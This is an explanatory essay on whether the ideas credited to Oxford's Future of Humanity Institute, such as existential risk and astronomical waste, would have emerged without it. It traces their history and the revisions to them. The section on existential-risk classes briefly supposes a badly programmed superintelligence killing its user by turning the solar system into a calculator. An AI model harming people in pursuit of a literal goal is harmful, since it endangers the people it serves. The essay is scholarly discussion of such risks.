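# Would the existential-risk concepts of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute have emerged without it?

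## The institute, its claims and the question of credit

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humankind's long-term prospects, including the ways it might end. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. Its members came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. They wrote about extinction, artificial intelligence, pandemics, the ethics of enhancing human abilities, and why nobody has yet seen signs of aliens.

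Five concepts carry much of FHI's reputation in the study of catastrophe. The closing web page of the Future of Humanity Institute gives these years for the main paper on each:

Existential risk (2002), astronomical waste (2003), information hazards (2011), the unilateralist's curse (2016), the vulnerable world hypothesis (2019).

Bostrom wrote the first two papers before FHI was founded in 2005, yet accounts of the institute still tend to list their ideas among its products.

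### How the institute began and ended

Bostrom took up his subject well before FHI existed. In the 1990s he joined the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits. According to the journalist Tom Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), other members included Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist who became one of FHI's first researchers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and by 2003 he held a postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

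The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. Bostrom had learned from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin planned to fund research of this kind, and he made his case to the university's development office. Staff at FHI liked to tell of a dinner at which Bostrom won Martin over, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point. A small part of the gift paid for a few people for three years. Martin meant to fund future-minded work at Oxford anyway, so without Bostrom's pitch that share would probably have gone to another group.

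FHI belonged to the philosophy faculty, drew its early funds from Martin's new interdisciplinary school, and shared offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The fullest account of its history is its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024). At first the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director. They spent much of their time on an EU-funded project on the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg recalls that the staff sometimes had to take on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The group also worked on catastrophe during this period. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risk, and Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published an edited book on the same theme. AI became a main topic only after 2009, when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk outgrew the rest and became the bestseller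 *Superintelligence* (2014).

The institute's funding sources that Sandberg itemises up to 2016 come to a little over £4 million, about 60% of it from Martin's school and most of the rest from the reinsurer Amlin and private donors. Larger sums came later, when the foundation Open Philanthropy granted £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Staff numbers peaked at around 40 just before the pandemic. By then four of the five papers were already in print, and Bostrom published the fifth in 2019, so this growth can explain little of the list.

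FHI staff were also involved in two rationalist forums, the blog Overcoming Bias (started in November 2006) and LessWrong, the site that grew out of it. Amateurs and academics used both to argue about reasoning, the future and AI. Sandberg counts the launch of Overcoming Bias as part of the institute's outreach, so it is harder to treat the forums as an independent source of ideas that would have existed without FHI.

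FHI's relations with the faculty went wrong in its last years. Starting in 2020, the faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. Ough mentions occasional negotiated exceptions in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history in the magazine *Asterisk*. Researchers left, a large part of the 2018 grant stayed unspent, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. People disagree about the cause. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", though he admits that the group put too little effort into university politics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former member of staff, wrote that FHI repeatedly suffered serious consequences for being uncooperative. Oxford also suspended Bostrom for part of 2023 while it investigated a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, for which he had apologised. The investigation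 ended in his favour. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part in the closure.

### What the final report claims

Near the end of his report, Sandberg remarks on how many basic concepts "originally invented at FHI" have become commonplace. He names twelve: existential risks, singletons, astronomical waste, information hazards, the unilateralist's curse, differential technological development, crucial considerations, exploratory engineering, whole brain emulation, macrostrategy, grand futures and structured transparency. He adds "numerous concepts in technical AI safety" without naming them. He leaves out the vulnerable world hypothesis, although elsewhere he describes Bostrom's paper on it as part of FHI's work.

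The institute's own evidence contradicts the claim, taken literally. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing web page labels both the 2002 paper on existential risks and the 2003 paper on astronomical waste "pre-FHI". Sandberg also calls the 2003 paper "pre-FHI", some thirty pages before he lists its concept as an FHI invention. In a footnote to that list, he traces differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones) to the 2002 paper.

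He also gives more careful versions of the claim. He grants that others had already considered the threat of extinction and its weight, and credits FHI with studying the subject systematically and building a field around it. He writes of the research topics in general that "for many of the topics FHI was not the only early actor", and that associates outside the institute often did most of the field-building. On this account, FHI offered a stable home where people in young fields could visit, talk and write. The closing web page has a milder version still, that FHI "was involved in the germination" of a range of ideas, including existential risk.

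None of this makes the report a bad source. Sandberg worked at the institute from January 2006 until it closed, he warns in his preamble that his account "will not be unbiased, nor complete", and he calls it an epitaph. The most likely explanation for the list is that "at FHI" had come to mean "by people we think of as FHI". Outsiders make the same mistake. According to the line under the title of Ough's magazine history, the centre brought us the concept of existential risk, but Ough writes in the text below that Bostrom was studying such risks as early as 2001, four years before the centre existed.

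### A test case: exploratory engineering

One item on the list, exploratory engineering, is easy to check because it came from someone other than Bostrom. It is a way of reasoning about machines that nobody can yet build. The engineer starts from old, well-tested physics, designs a device with generous safety margins, and calculates how it would perform. The result is a lower bound on what future engineers, with better tools, should be able to achieve. It does not predict whether anyone will build the device.

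Sandberg writes that Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his early proposals on nanotechnology, pioneered the method at FHI. Drexler joined in 2011, but by then he had been using the method for decades. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) already argued that some predictions about a technology that did not exist could be trusted. (Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute, so it is not an independent source, but readers can check the book itself.) His technical sequel, *Nanosystems* (1992), has an appendix on method, with sections on upper and lower bounds, accurate modelling, and how a design can deserve confidence when much of its detail is still missing.

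In that appendix Drexler called the method "theoretical applied science", but the name on Sandberg's list, "exploratory engineering", is nearly as old. The computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, treated "exploratory or speculative engineering" as a synonym and referred readers to *Nanosystems* for more. He compared the method to theoretical computer science, because it identifies what is easy, hard and impossible and leaves the building to others. He excluded wormholes because the physics is too new, and breakthroughs in weather forecasting because they would need new science as well as new engineering. The term was in use on the rationalist forums before Drexler joined FHI. LessWrong's wiki entry *Exploratory engineering* dates from January 2010 or earlier and links to a text by Drexler.

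The idea of exploratory engineering, a full written treatment of it and the name all existed by 1994. FHI researchers used the method, for example to estimate how fast an advanced civilisation could spread between galaxies, and that may have brought it new readers. Sandberg gets the order right in an earlier chapter, where he describes Drexler as already "a pioneer of exploratory engineering" when he arrived at FHI.

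### Two comparisons and four things that can emerge

FHI deserves credit for the difference between the world with the institute and the world that would have existed without it. This counterfactual credit can be quite different from ordinary credit, which goes to whoever published first. Someone may publish first and make little difference because somebody else would have published the same idea a year later. An institute may also make a difference only by speeding up an idea that would otherwise have come ten years later.

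The question can mean a world without the institute or one in which Bostrom never worked on these subjects, and the two are easily confused. Without the institute, Martin's money would have gone elsewhere and Bostrom would have carried on in some other post. This is plausible, since he already had a fellowship at Oxford and had written two of the five papers. He would probably have had more teaching and less freedom to choose topics, although the early FHI was less free than its reputation suggests, given the time its few researchers spent on enhancement ethics. If Bostrom had never worked on these subjects, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, Drexler and MIRI would still have been around, but the 2002 and 2003 papers would not exist, and very likely FHI would not have either.

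For those two papers the first comparison is almost trivial, because the institute did not exist when they were written and could only have affected what became of them afterwards. The second comparison is the informative one. For the papers of 2011, 2016 and 2019, both comparisons are open and may well have different results.

The answer also depends on what "the idea of existential risk" means. It may mean the bare thought, which someone can have briefly and forget; the name, which lets people find each other's work and argue about the same thing; a worked-out treatment, meaning a text with definitions, cases and replies to objections; or uptake, the use other people make of the idea. An idea can depend on the institute for one of these but not for another.

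One example is whole brain emulation, also on Sandberg's list, which is the proposal to scan a brain and run a working copy of it as software. The idea of uploading a mind did not originate with FHI. It was familiar to transhumanists, and Ough describes it as a particular interest of Sandberg's within that movement. But FHI held a workshop on emulation in May 2007, which led to a detailed roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, published in 2008, of the technological advances it would require. Without FHI, the idea would still exist, but the roadmap probably would not, at least in that form and in that year.

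Evidence for either comparison has to come from people who had the same ideas earlier or at about the same time, and from how far they took them. But many of the people who might count as independent were in touch with one another. Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Drexler all moved in Extropian circles. FHI staff helped create several later venues for the subject, including Overcoming Bias, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's administrator, became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which began in 2012. If someone in this network developed a similar idea at about the same time as Bostrom, that is weak evidence that the idea would have emerged without him, because they may have picked it up from him. It is better evidence that the idea could have emerged without the institute, because most of these people had met on a mailing list years before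 Martin funded it.

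## Existential risk and its classification

Existential risk is the oldest of the five concepts. Bostrom introduced it in *Existential Risks* (2002) by sorting dangers of every kind along three dimensions. Scope is the number of people at risk, intensity is how badly each of them would suffer, and probability is the best current estimate, necessarily subjective, of how likely the bad outcome is. He drew a grid from scope and intensity. Scope could be personal, local or global, and intensity could be endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal one kills them or does irreversible damage that radically limits the life they can live.

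Bostrom sorted risks into six boxes by whether they are personal, local or global, and whether they are endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and death is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. He marked the last box, for global and terminal risks, with an X and called these risks existential.

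Bostrom's formal definition covers any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second condition, humanity could survive for millions of years and still have suffered an existential disaster if it had permanently lost most of its potential. The extinction of *Homo sapiens* need not count if intelligent descendants carry on. He classed a world war with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable.

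Since probability in Bostrom's sense depends on what people know, a danger can be existential even if it later turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but nobody could be sure at the time, so he counts the test as the first man-made existential risk.

He gave several reasons for treating these risks separately. Nobody can learn from an existential disaster by trial and error, so precautions have to work the first time. Human instincts and institutions developed through experience with smaller disasters. Protection is also a global public good. It benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so markets tend to supply too little.

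### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. He took their names from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper", and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

A bang is a relatively sudden extinction, caused by accident or deliberate destruction. Bostrom listed bangs in rough order of probability, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top, ahead of nuclear war, and asteroids near the bottom. The list also includes badly programmed superintelligence. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

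In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of people with greatly enhanced minds, bodies and lifespans. Civilization might collapse after using up the coal, oil and ores that a second attempt would need, or a world government might freeze technology forever. The obstacles to posthumanity might also prove too great. Bostrom called this last case "technological arrest", and it shows how much his transhumanism shaped the definition, because even a peaceful world that never became posthuman would count as an existential disaster.

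A shriek is a future in which some form of posthumanity arrives but realizes only a small part of what was possible and desirable. For example, one person's uploaded mind might improve itself until nobody could compete with it, and then stop everyone else from uploading. The world would then reflect the preferences of a single egoist.

In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually loses the things people value. Bostrom's proposed cause was competition. Minds that can copy themselves evolve quickly, and those that spend resources on play or other unproductive pursuits lose ground to those that don't. Any society that protected such pursuits would fall behind societies that did not, so he suspected that only a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organization, could prevent the loss.

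Nick Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion. He wrote that even at 1%, the subject would deserve serious attention because so much is at stake.

Bostrom's practical advice was a rule of thumb he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nothing people do can rule out imminent extinction, so that is always the worst case. Maximin therefore recommends whatever brings the most benefit before the end, which Bostrom joked meant that everybody should start partying. Maxipok avoids this problem because it works with probabilities. It is crude, since it does not rank one okay outcome above another, and Bostrom offered it only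 as a way of setting priorities. The strength of the case for it depends on how large the future could be, which he calculated in his next paper, on astronomical waste. The 2002 paper also covers the open publication of dangerous research and pre-emptive action against states, two themes of his later work.

### Where the paper came from

Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when he wrote the paper. He presented an early version in April 2001 at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. The institute's main interest was nanotechnology, which may help explain why nanotechnology comes first in the list of bangs. He later told the institute's readers about a longer version in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, writing that it concerned "what I call 'existential risks'" and suggesting that it might become a Foresight white paper.

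Bostrom announced his 2002 paper on the Extropians mailing list on 12 May 2001, in a post titled *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2001). The abstract in the post already contains both halves of the definition, covering threats to the survival of intelligent life and threats that could permanently ruin civilization's potential. The post is the earliest known dated use of the term in his sense. The phrase "what I call" indicates that he regarded the term as his own coinage, and a decade later he still cited the 2002 paper as the source of the concept. Earlier uses may yet turn up in the archives of such mailing lists, and the two words may well occur together in older existentialist writing about the risks an individual takes in choosing how to live.

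In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanked people who had commented on the paper, including John Leslie, a Canadian philosopher who had written a book on human extinction, the economist Robin Hanson, the astronomer Milan Ćirković, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, and several writers on nanotechnology. He also thanked Bill Joy, a computer scientist whose 2000 *Wired* article on the dangers of new technology had caused a stir, and the philosophers Keith DeRose and Peter Singer for discussions. This circle of transhumanists, nanotechnologists and a few academics did not depend on an Oxford institute, though some of them later worked with FHI.

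Bostrom was based at Yale when *Existential Risks* (2002) came out, according to a note in the paper's record in Oxford's research archive. The paper's later links to Oxford can cause confusion, since the archive holds a copy and Bostrom's own page for the paper has "Oxford University" beneath his name.

### The revisions of 2008, 2013 and 2020

Bostrom's first grid implied that ageing is an existential risk, because it is global and terminal, even though humanity survives the death of each generation. According to Émile Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, this flaw led Bostrom to widen the grid by 2008 with a category for harms that affect all later generations.

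Bostrom (2013) extended the classification in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, written at FHI. He now graded scope as personal, local, global, trans-generational (numerous generations) or pan-generational (all or almost all future generations), and severity as imperceptible, endurable or crushing. Existential risks are at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. In a note, he allowed for further categories, such as "hellish" severity for states much worse than death, but did not pursue them.

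He also changed the definition. The extinction of intelligent life now counted only if it was *premature*, and the permanent loss of its potential counted only if that potential was for *desirable* development. A civilization that achieves most of what it could and then dies out when the universe runs down is, in his words, an existential success.

Bostrom gave the four classes plainer names and based them on technological maturity instead of posthumanity. Technological maturity means having capabilities that give a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In the four classes, humanity dies out before maturity, survives but never reaches it, reaches it in a form that is already spoiled, or reaches it in a good form that is later ruined.

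| Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom 2013 | Ord 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Bang: sudden extinction | Human extinction: before technological maturity, at any speed | Extinction |
| Crunch: survival without posthumanity | Permanent stagnation: survival without technological maturity | Unrecoverable collapse, or dystopia if a regime blocks progress |
| Shriek: a narrow and poor form of posthumanity | Flawed realization: maturity with a dismal and irreparable flaw | Unrecoverable dystopia |
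| Whimper: gradual loss of what people value | Flawed realization if the starting conditions doom it, otherwise subsequent ruination | No separate class |

The rows match only roughly. In 2002 Bostrom treated erosion through competition as a whimper. By 2013 he thought that a civilization doomed to such erosion was flawed from the outset, so he moved the case to flawed realization. The change matters in practice because he held that people today can affect subsequent ruination only by reaching maturity on good terms, and they might still influence those terms.

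Permanent stagnation now had three subclasses: a collapse without recovery, a plateau, and an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. Bostrom doubted the cycle because its cause would have to destroy civilization every time without ever killing everyone. Flawed realization now covered a possibility that the older names had hidden, that machines might replace people and build a rich, capable civilization with nobody conscious to enjoy it.

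Bostrom also stated that the concept is partly a value judgement. Whether humanity has died out or stagnated is a matter of fact, but whether its mature civilization is dismally flawed depends on what is worth having. He argued that people who are unsure what is worth having should keep their options open until they know more.

The new vocabulary made the idea easier to accept for readers who had no wish to become posthuman. Bostrom kept some of the transhumanism, though, and still wrote that closing off any chance of transforming human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

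Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, simplified the concept again in his book *The Precipice* (2020). As Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* reports, Ord defined existential risks as those that "threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential". He dropped the reference to technological maturity and distinguished between extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and inescapable dystopia. The wording suits general readers, and it leaves open what the potential is for. Ord put the total risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His table does not list nanotechnology separately, although it came first on the 2002 list of bangs.

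### Objections to the definition

Torres pointed out in 2015 that two definitions of existential risk were in circulation. Each has a counterexample. One definition, which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used on its website, equated existential risk with the extinction of the human species. If humans evolved over millions of years into a wiser, kinder species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, so this definition would count a welcome outcome as a catastrophe. The other, Bostrom's of 2002, concerns the survival and potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. If uploaded copies of a religious extremist became superintelligent, killed everyone and built a flourishing galactic civilization, such life would have survived with its potential intact, so Bostrom's definition would not cover the killing of all humans.

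Torres proposed defining the victims as the present population or any future population that we care about. Bostrom's addition of the word "desirable" works in a similar way, because people who think the extremist's civilization worthless can now call its victory an existential catastrophe. Both changes make the definition depend on values without settling whose values count. Torres had raised this problem too, pointing out that a transhumanist, an anarcho-primitivist who wants to return to hunting and gathering, and someone who measures progress by happiness would all describe humanity's potential differently.

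Torres also objected to the word "permanent", because a civilization that lay in ruins for a billion years and then recovered would not count as having suffered an existential disaster. The objection to the wording is fair, but it would rarely matter, since nobody who has to act beforehand could tell a billion years of ruin from permanent ruin.

In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object to the high bar for existential risk. They think it downgrades mass suffering that humanity could survive. Bostrom's remark that endurable does not mean acceptable partly answers this objection. But maxipok gives priority to existential risks, and any definition that requires permanence will exclude some of the worst events in history.

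### The older thought

Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, argues that the idea of human extinction is distinct from ancient stories about the end of the world, and much younger. In religious and ancient accounts something of value always continues, in an afterlife or a new cycle of creation, whereas extinction means that the universe goes on without people, to no purpose. Moynihan dates the first naturalistic speculation about extinction to the 1750s, and identifies Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) as the first novel in which humanity dies out while the rest of nature carries on. He worked with FHI, which gives some weight to his placing so much of the idea's history before the institute.

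The moral judgement is also old. Hear This Idea quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 called a failure to prevent extinction "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view.

Some earlier writers considered risks other than extinction. Moynihan credits the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal with the first coherent account, around 1930, of humanity's long-term potential and how it might be lost. Haldane noted that people might survive the collapse of civilization but never regain an advanced one, an outcome Bostrom later called a crunch. Harper (2021) adds in *Elites Against Extinction* that many of these writers were eugenicists, which he says Moynihan's book leaves out. In 1923 Haldane imagined a future in which only artificial wombs had saved civilization from the greater fertility of "less desirable" people. Bostrom included the same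 worry among his crunches in 2002, as "dysgenic" pressures, but dismissed it as too slow to matter.

The danger became concrete after 1945. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, name Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) as the first non-fiction book to classify the whole range of possible existential catastrophes. Asimov sorted them by what they would destroy, from the universe down to the Sun, the Earth, human life and civilization alone. His classification, which included a disaster with survivors, was published more than twenty years before Bostrom's. But it is based on the physical extent of the damage, so a stable world tyranny or a future of unconscious machines has no obvious place in it.

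Three important arguments about why extinction matters appeared between 1982 and 1984. The journalist Jonathan Schell wrote in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that nuclear war could prevent all future generations from being born as well as kill the living. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in 1983 that a war that caused extinction would be far worse than one that killed hundreds of millions, because of all the people who would never be born. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He believed most people see a greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99% than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the death of everyone would end human history, which may have barely begun.

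Schell, Sagan and Parfit were all writing about nuclear war and extinction. But if the loss of the future is what makes the death of the last 1% so terrible, then any event that forfeits the future should be comparably bad, even if people survive it. Bostrom's definition includes such events. He does not seem to have got this idea directly from the three, since his 2002 paper cites none of them in its 104 references, and he quoted Parfit's comparison only in the later paper. He did cite Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996), for its survey of threats and its chapter on the ethics of extinction. Leslie's book, the nearest thing to a predecessor, catalogued the threats, put the risk above 30% within five centuries and discussed the ethics, but its subject was extinction.

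Two books soon followed Bostrom's paper. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave present civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century in *Our Final Century* (2003). Richard Posner, an American judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to extreme risks in *Catastrophe* (2004). Rees and Posner could both have read Bostrom, so their books are not clear evidence of independent discovery. They do show that well-known authors wanted to write about the whole range of dangers at that time. Neither book organized the subject around the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

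### Rival framings

Global catastrophic risk was the most likely substitute for existential risk. It covers any very great worldwide harm, and a funder or a minister can grasp it without a theory of humanity's potential. But that breadth makes it unsuitable for Bostrom's purpose. It includes both a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and one that kills everybody, so it does not mark the difference that Parfit thought greatest. FHI also did much to establish the term through its 2008 conference and book, so without the institute the term might have been a weaker rival.

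"Ultimate harm" came closer. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who argued from 2008 onwards that people need moral enhancement to survive their own technology, used the term for events that would make worthwhile life on this planet forever impossible. It covers extinction and survival in hopeless misery, but not a comfortable society that never fulfils most of its potential. It also has no classification of risks and no rule like maxipok. Savulescu directed the Uehiro Centre, which shared offices with FHI, so the term is poor evidence of what philosophers would have produced without contact with Bostrom.

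If Bostrom had never written about existential risk, people would probably have used the ordinary phrase "human extinction" for most of what the term now covers, with Leslie and Parfit as the standard references.

### What depended on FHI and what on Bostrom

The idea of existential risk, the term and the first full treatment all existed by March 2002, before the institute was founded. The later versions are harder to judge. Bostrom could have noticed the problem with ageing in any job, and he had come close in 2002, in a footnote that treats the world's 150,000 deaths a day as a possible existential disaster in progress. The 2013 classes took more work, but he would probably have produced something like them elsewhere, perhaps later. Ord had studied under Parfit and might have reached the subject without FHI, though *The Precipice* builds directly on Bostrom's concept and Ord wrote it as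 Bostrom's colleague.

The concept also began to spread before FHI existed, but among people who knew Bostrom. In 2002 Atkins, whom Bostrom had thanked in his paper, recommended it to a mailing list in *Re: Top 10 ways the world will end* as one of the more definitive works in its area. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Existential risk*, LessWrong's focus on the subject also goes back to Bostrom's writing from before the institute. Academics were slower to take up the concept. In 2013, when FHI was eight years old, Bostrom still described scholarly treatments of existential risk or human extinction as rare, and his four examples included his own paper and Leslie's book. Cambridge's centre had put "existential risk" in its name the year before, and Harper credits Bostrom's work with helping to inspire the centre. He also thinks that the field exists largely thanks to Bostrom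 and his associates. Since most of those associates worked at FHI or alongside it, the institute may well have sped up academic uptake by some years, even though it played no part in the idea's origin.

Much more would have been different without Bostrom. Concern about extinction would still have grown, because Leslie, Rees and Posner were writing about it and Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* names Parfit's writing as a motive for the modern movement. MIRI would still have warned about badly programmed AI. But the name would very likely be missing, as would the single category that groups extinction, permanent collapse and permanent tyranny because all of them forfeit the future. Haldane and Asimov had parts of this idea and Parfit had the reason for combining them, but nobody is known to have done so in the eighteen years between *Reasons and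 Persons* and Bostrom's paper. Beard and Torres (2020), in *Ripples on the great sea of life*, also date the field's emergence from the formal concept, although worries about extinction go back to the nineteenth century.

Someone would probably have made the connection eventually, most likely a student of Parfit's or a writer on AI, since a powerful machine with the wrong goals could determine the whole future while leaving people alive. Until then, anyone worried about a permanent world dictatorship, or about a wealthy civilization with nobody conscious in it, would have had to fit that worry into a literature about extinction.

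## Astronomical waste

The case for Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of putting the avoidance of existential disaster first, rests on how much there is to lose. His seven-page paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, estimates the amount. In the strict sense, astronomical waste is the value that people lose for every year they delay settling space, because the energy that stars radiate into empty space in the meantime cannot be recovered.

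### The calculation

Bostrom roughly estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, and a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human brain should take at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so each star could power simulations of 10²⁵ minds.

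If a simulated life lasts about a century, then each century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹.

The computing power of a star is the least reliable of the three figures. Bostrom took it from Robert Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), a manuscript about giant computers built around stars. Bradbury warned that it had not been peer-reviewed and that readers should cite it only if they could convince themselves it was accurate. The calculation also assumes that a simulated person would be conscious. For readers who doubt this, Bostrom added a second estimate with biological humans only. If 10¹⁰ of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still lose over 10¹³ lives.

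The argument also rests on ethical assumptions. The future lives have to be worth living, one person's happiness must not count for less because many others are happy, and happiness must not count for much less because it comes later. Even a constant discount rate of 1% a year would break the last condition, because settlers travelling at the speed of light would need tens of millions of years to reach most of the supercluster, and the discount would reduce the value of anything that far off to almost nothing. Bostrom noted that utilitarians usually reject such discounting, though he admitted that they might have to compromise if their actions could affect infinitely many people.

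### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom concluded that haste should not be the priority by comparing the loss from delaying colonization with the loss from never colonizing at all. The figures for delay alone seem to support haste, because bringing colonization forward by a single second would add 10²⁹ lives, far more than any charity could hope to save.

If a civilization could use the supercluster for one billion years, it would lose a billionth of the total value to a one-year delay and all of it to an existential disaster. Cutting the probability of disaster by one percentage point would therefore be worth as much as avoiding ten million years of delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom put the figure at over 10 million years. Nobody today can speed up or slow down colonization by anywhere near that much.

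Population size does not affect this comparison between safety and speed. Doubling the number of people each star can support doubles the losses from both delay and disaster, so safety outweighs speed by the same factor with 10²³ people as with 10³⁸. The size of these numbers matters only when someone compares either goal with present-day causes such as curing a disease.

The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good. Its entry *Astronomical waste* gives another version of the reasoning, based on a 2013 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The universe is about ten billion years old, so its resources probably decay by no more than about one part in ten billion per year. A decade's delay then loses about a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade means an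 expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

On this reasoning, speeding up or slowing down technology matters almost entirely because of its effect on risk. New technologies are the source of most existential risk, but they can also protect people, so delay is not always good.

### People who already exist

Many people see no moral reason to create extra happy people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and only people who exist or will exist anyway count. This view excludes the 10³⁸ merely possible lives. In practice it also excludes nearly everyone born in the future because, as Bostrom pointed out, any action with large effects changes which sperm fertilizes which egg and therefore who is born.

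On a person-affecting view, extinction would cut perhaps forty years from the life of each of the six billion people then alive. Bostrom thought this would be a vast disaster, but of the same order as world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be one very important cause among several. That conclusion changes if some people alive now might live long enough to use the resources of space, perhaps because medicine can stop ageing. Bostrom argued that technological forecasts are too unreliable to put the chance of this below about 1%, and that the benefit would be enormous. Someone with a person-affecting view should then care a great deal about safety, but also about speed, because people who die before the technology arrives get nothing from it.

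The two views differ greatly in how much delay they justify. About 150,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.7% of the world's population each year. Suppose a safe transition to advanced technology would give everyone still alive an extremely long life. A year's delay would then deny that life to 0.7% of people, so it is worth accepting only if it lowers the risk of disaster by about 0.7 percentage points or more. By this rough calculation, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth about a year and a half of delay, whereas the utilitarian would accept ten million years.

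Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out this side of the argument for AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and concludes that people alive today should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises their life expectancy unless the chance of disaster exceeds about 97%. For a person with forty years left, a 3% chance of living another 1,400 gives slightly more on average, 42 years. He then adds models that allow for progress in safety, the declining value of extra years and special concern for the worst off. For many settings of these models, he recommends moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment. His abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing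 for superintelligence* (2026), describes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Other readers worried that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general case for speed and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom apparently replied in the LessWrong discussion that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixture. When he posted the paper, he also warned that he had planned to analyse the timing that minimizes existential risk, but had left this for future work that might never get done. The 2003 argument for safety is therefore still his answer to that question, and the two papers reach different conclusions because they count different people.

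### Objections

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges large estimates of the future's value in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He starts with a simple model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value *v* and every century carries the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 1 in 6, Toby Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, humanity can expect about five more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to six. The gain is one century's value whatever *r* is, because the same risk returns in every later century.

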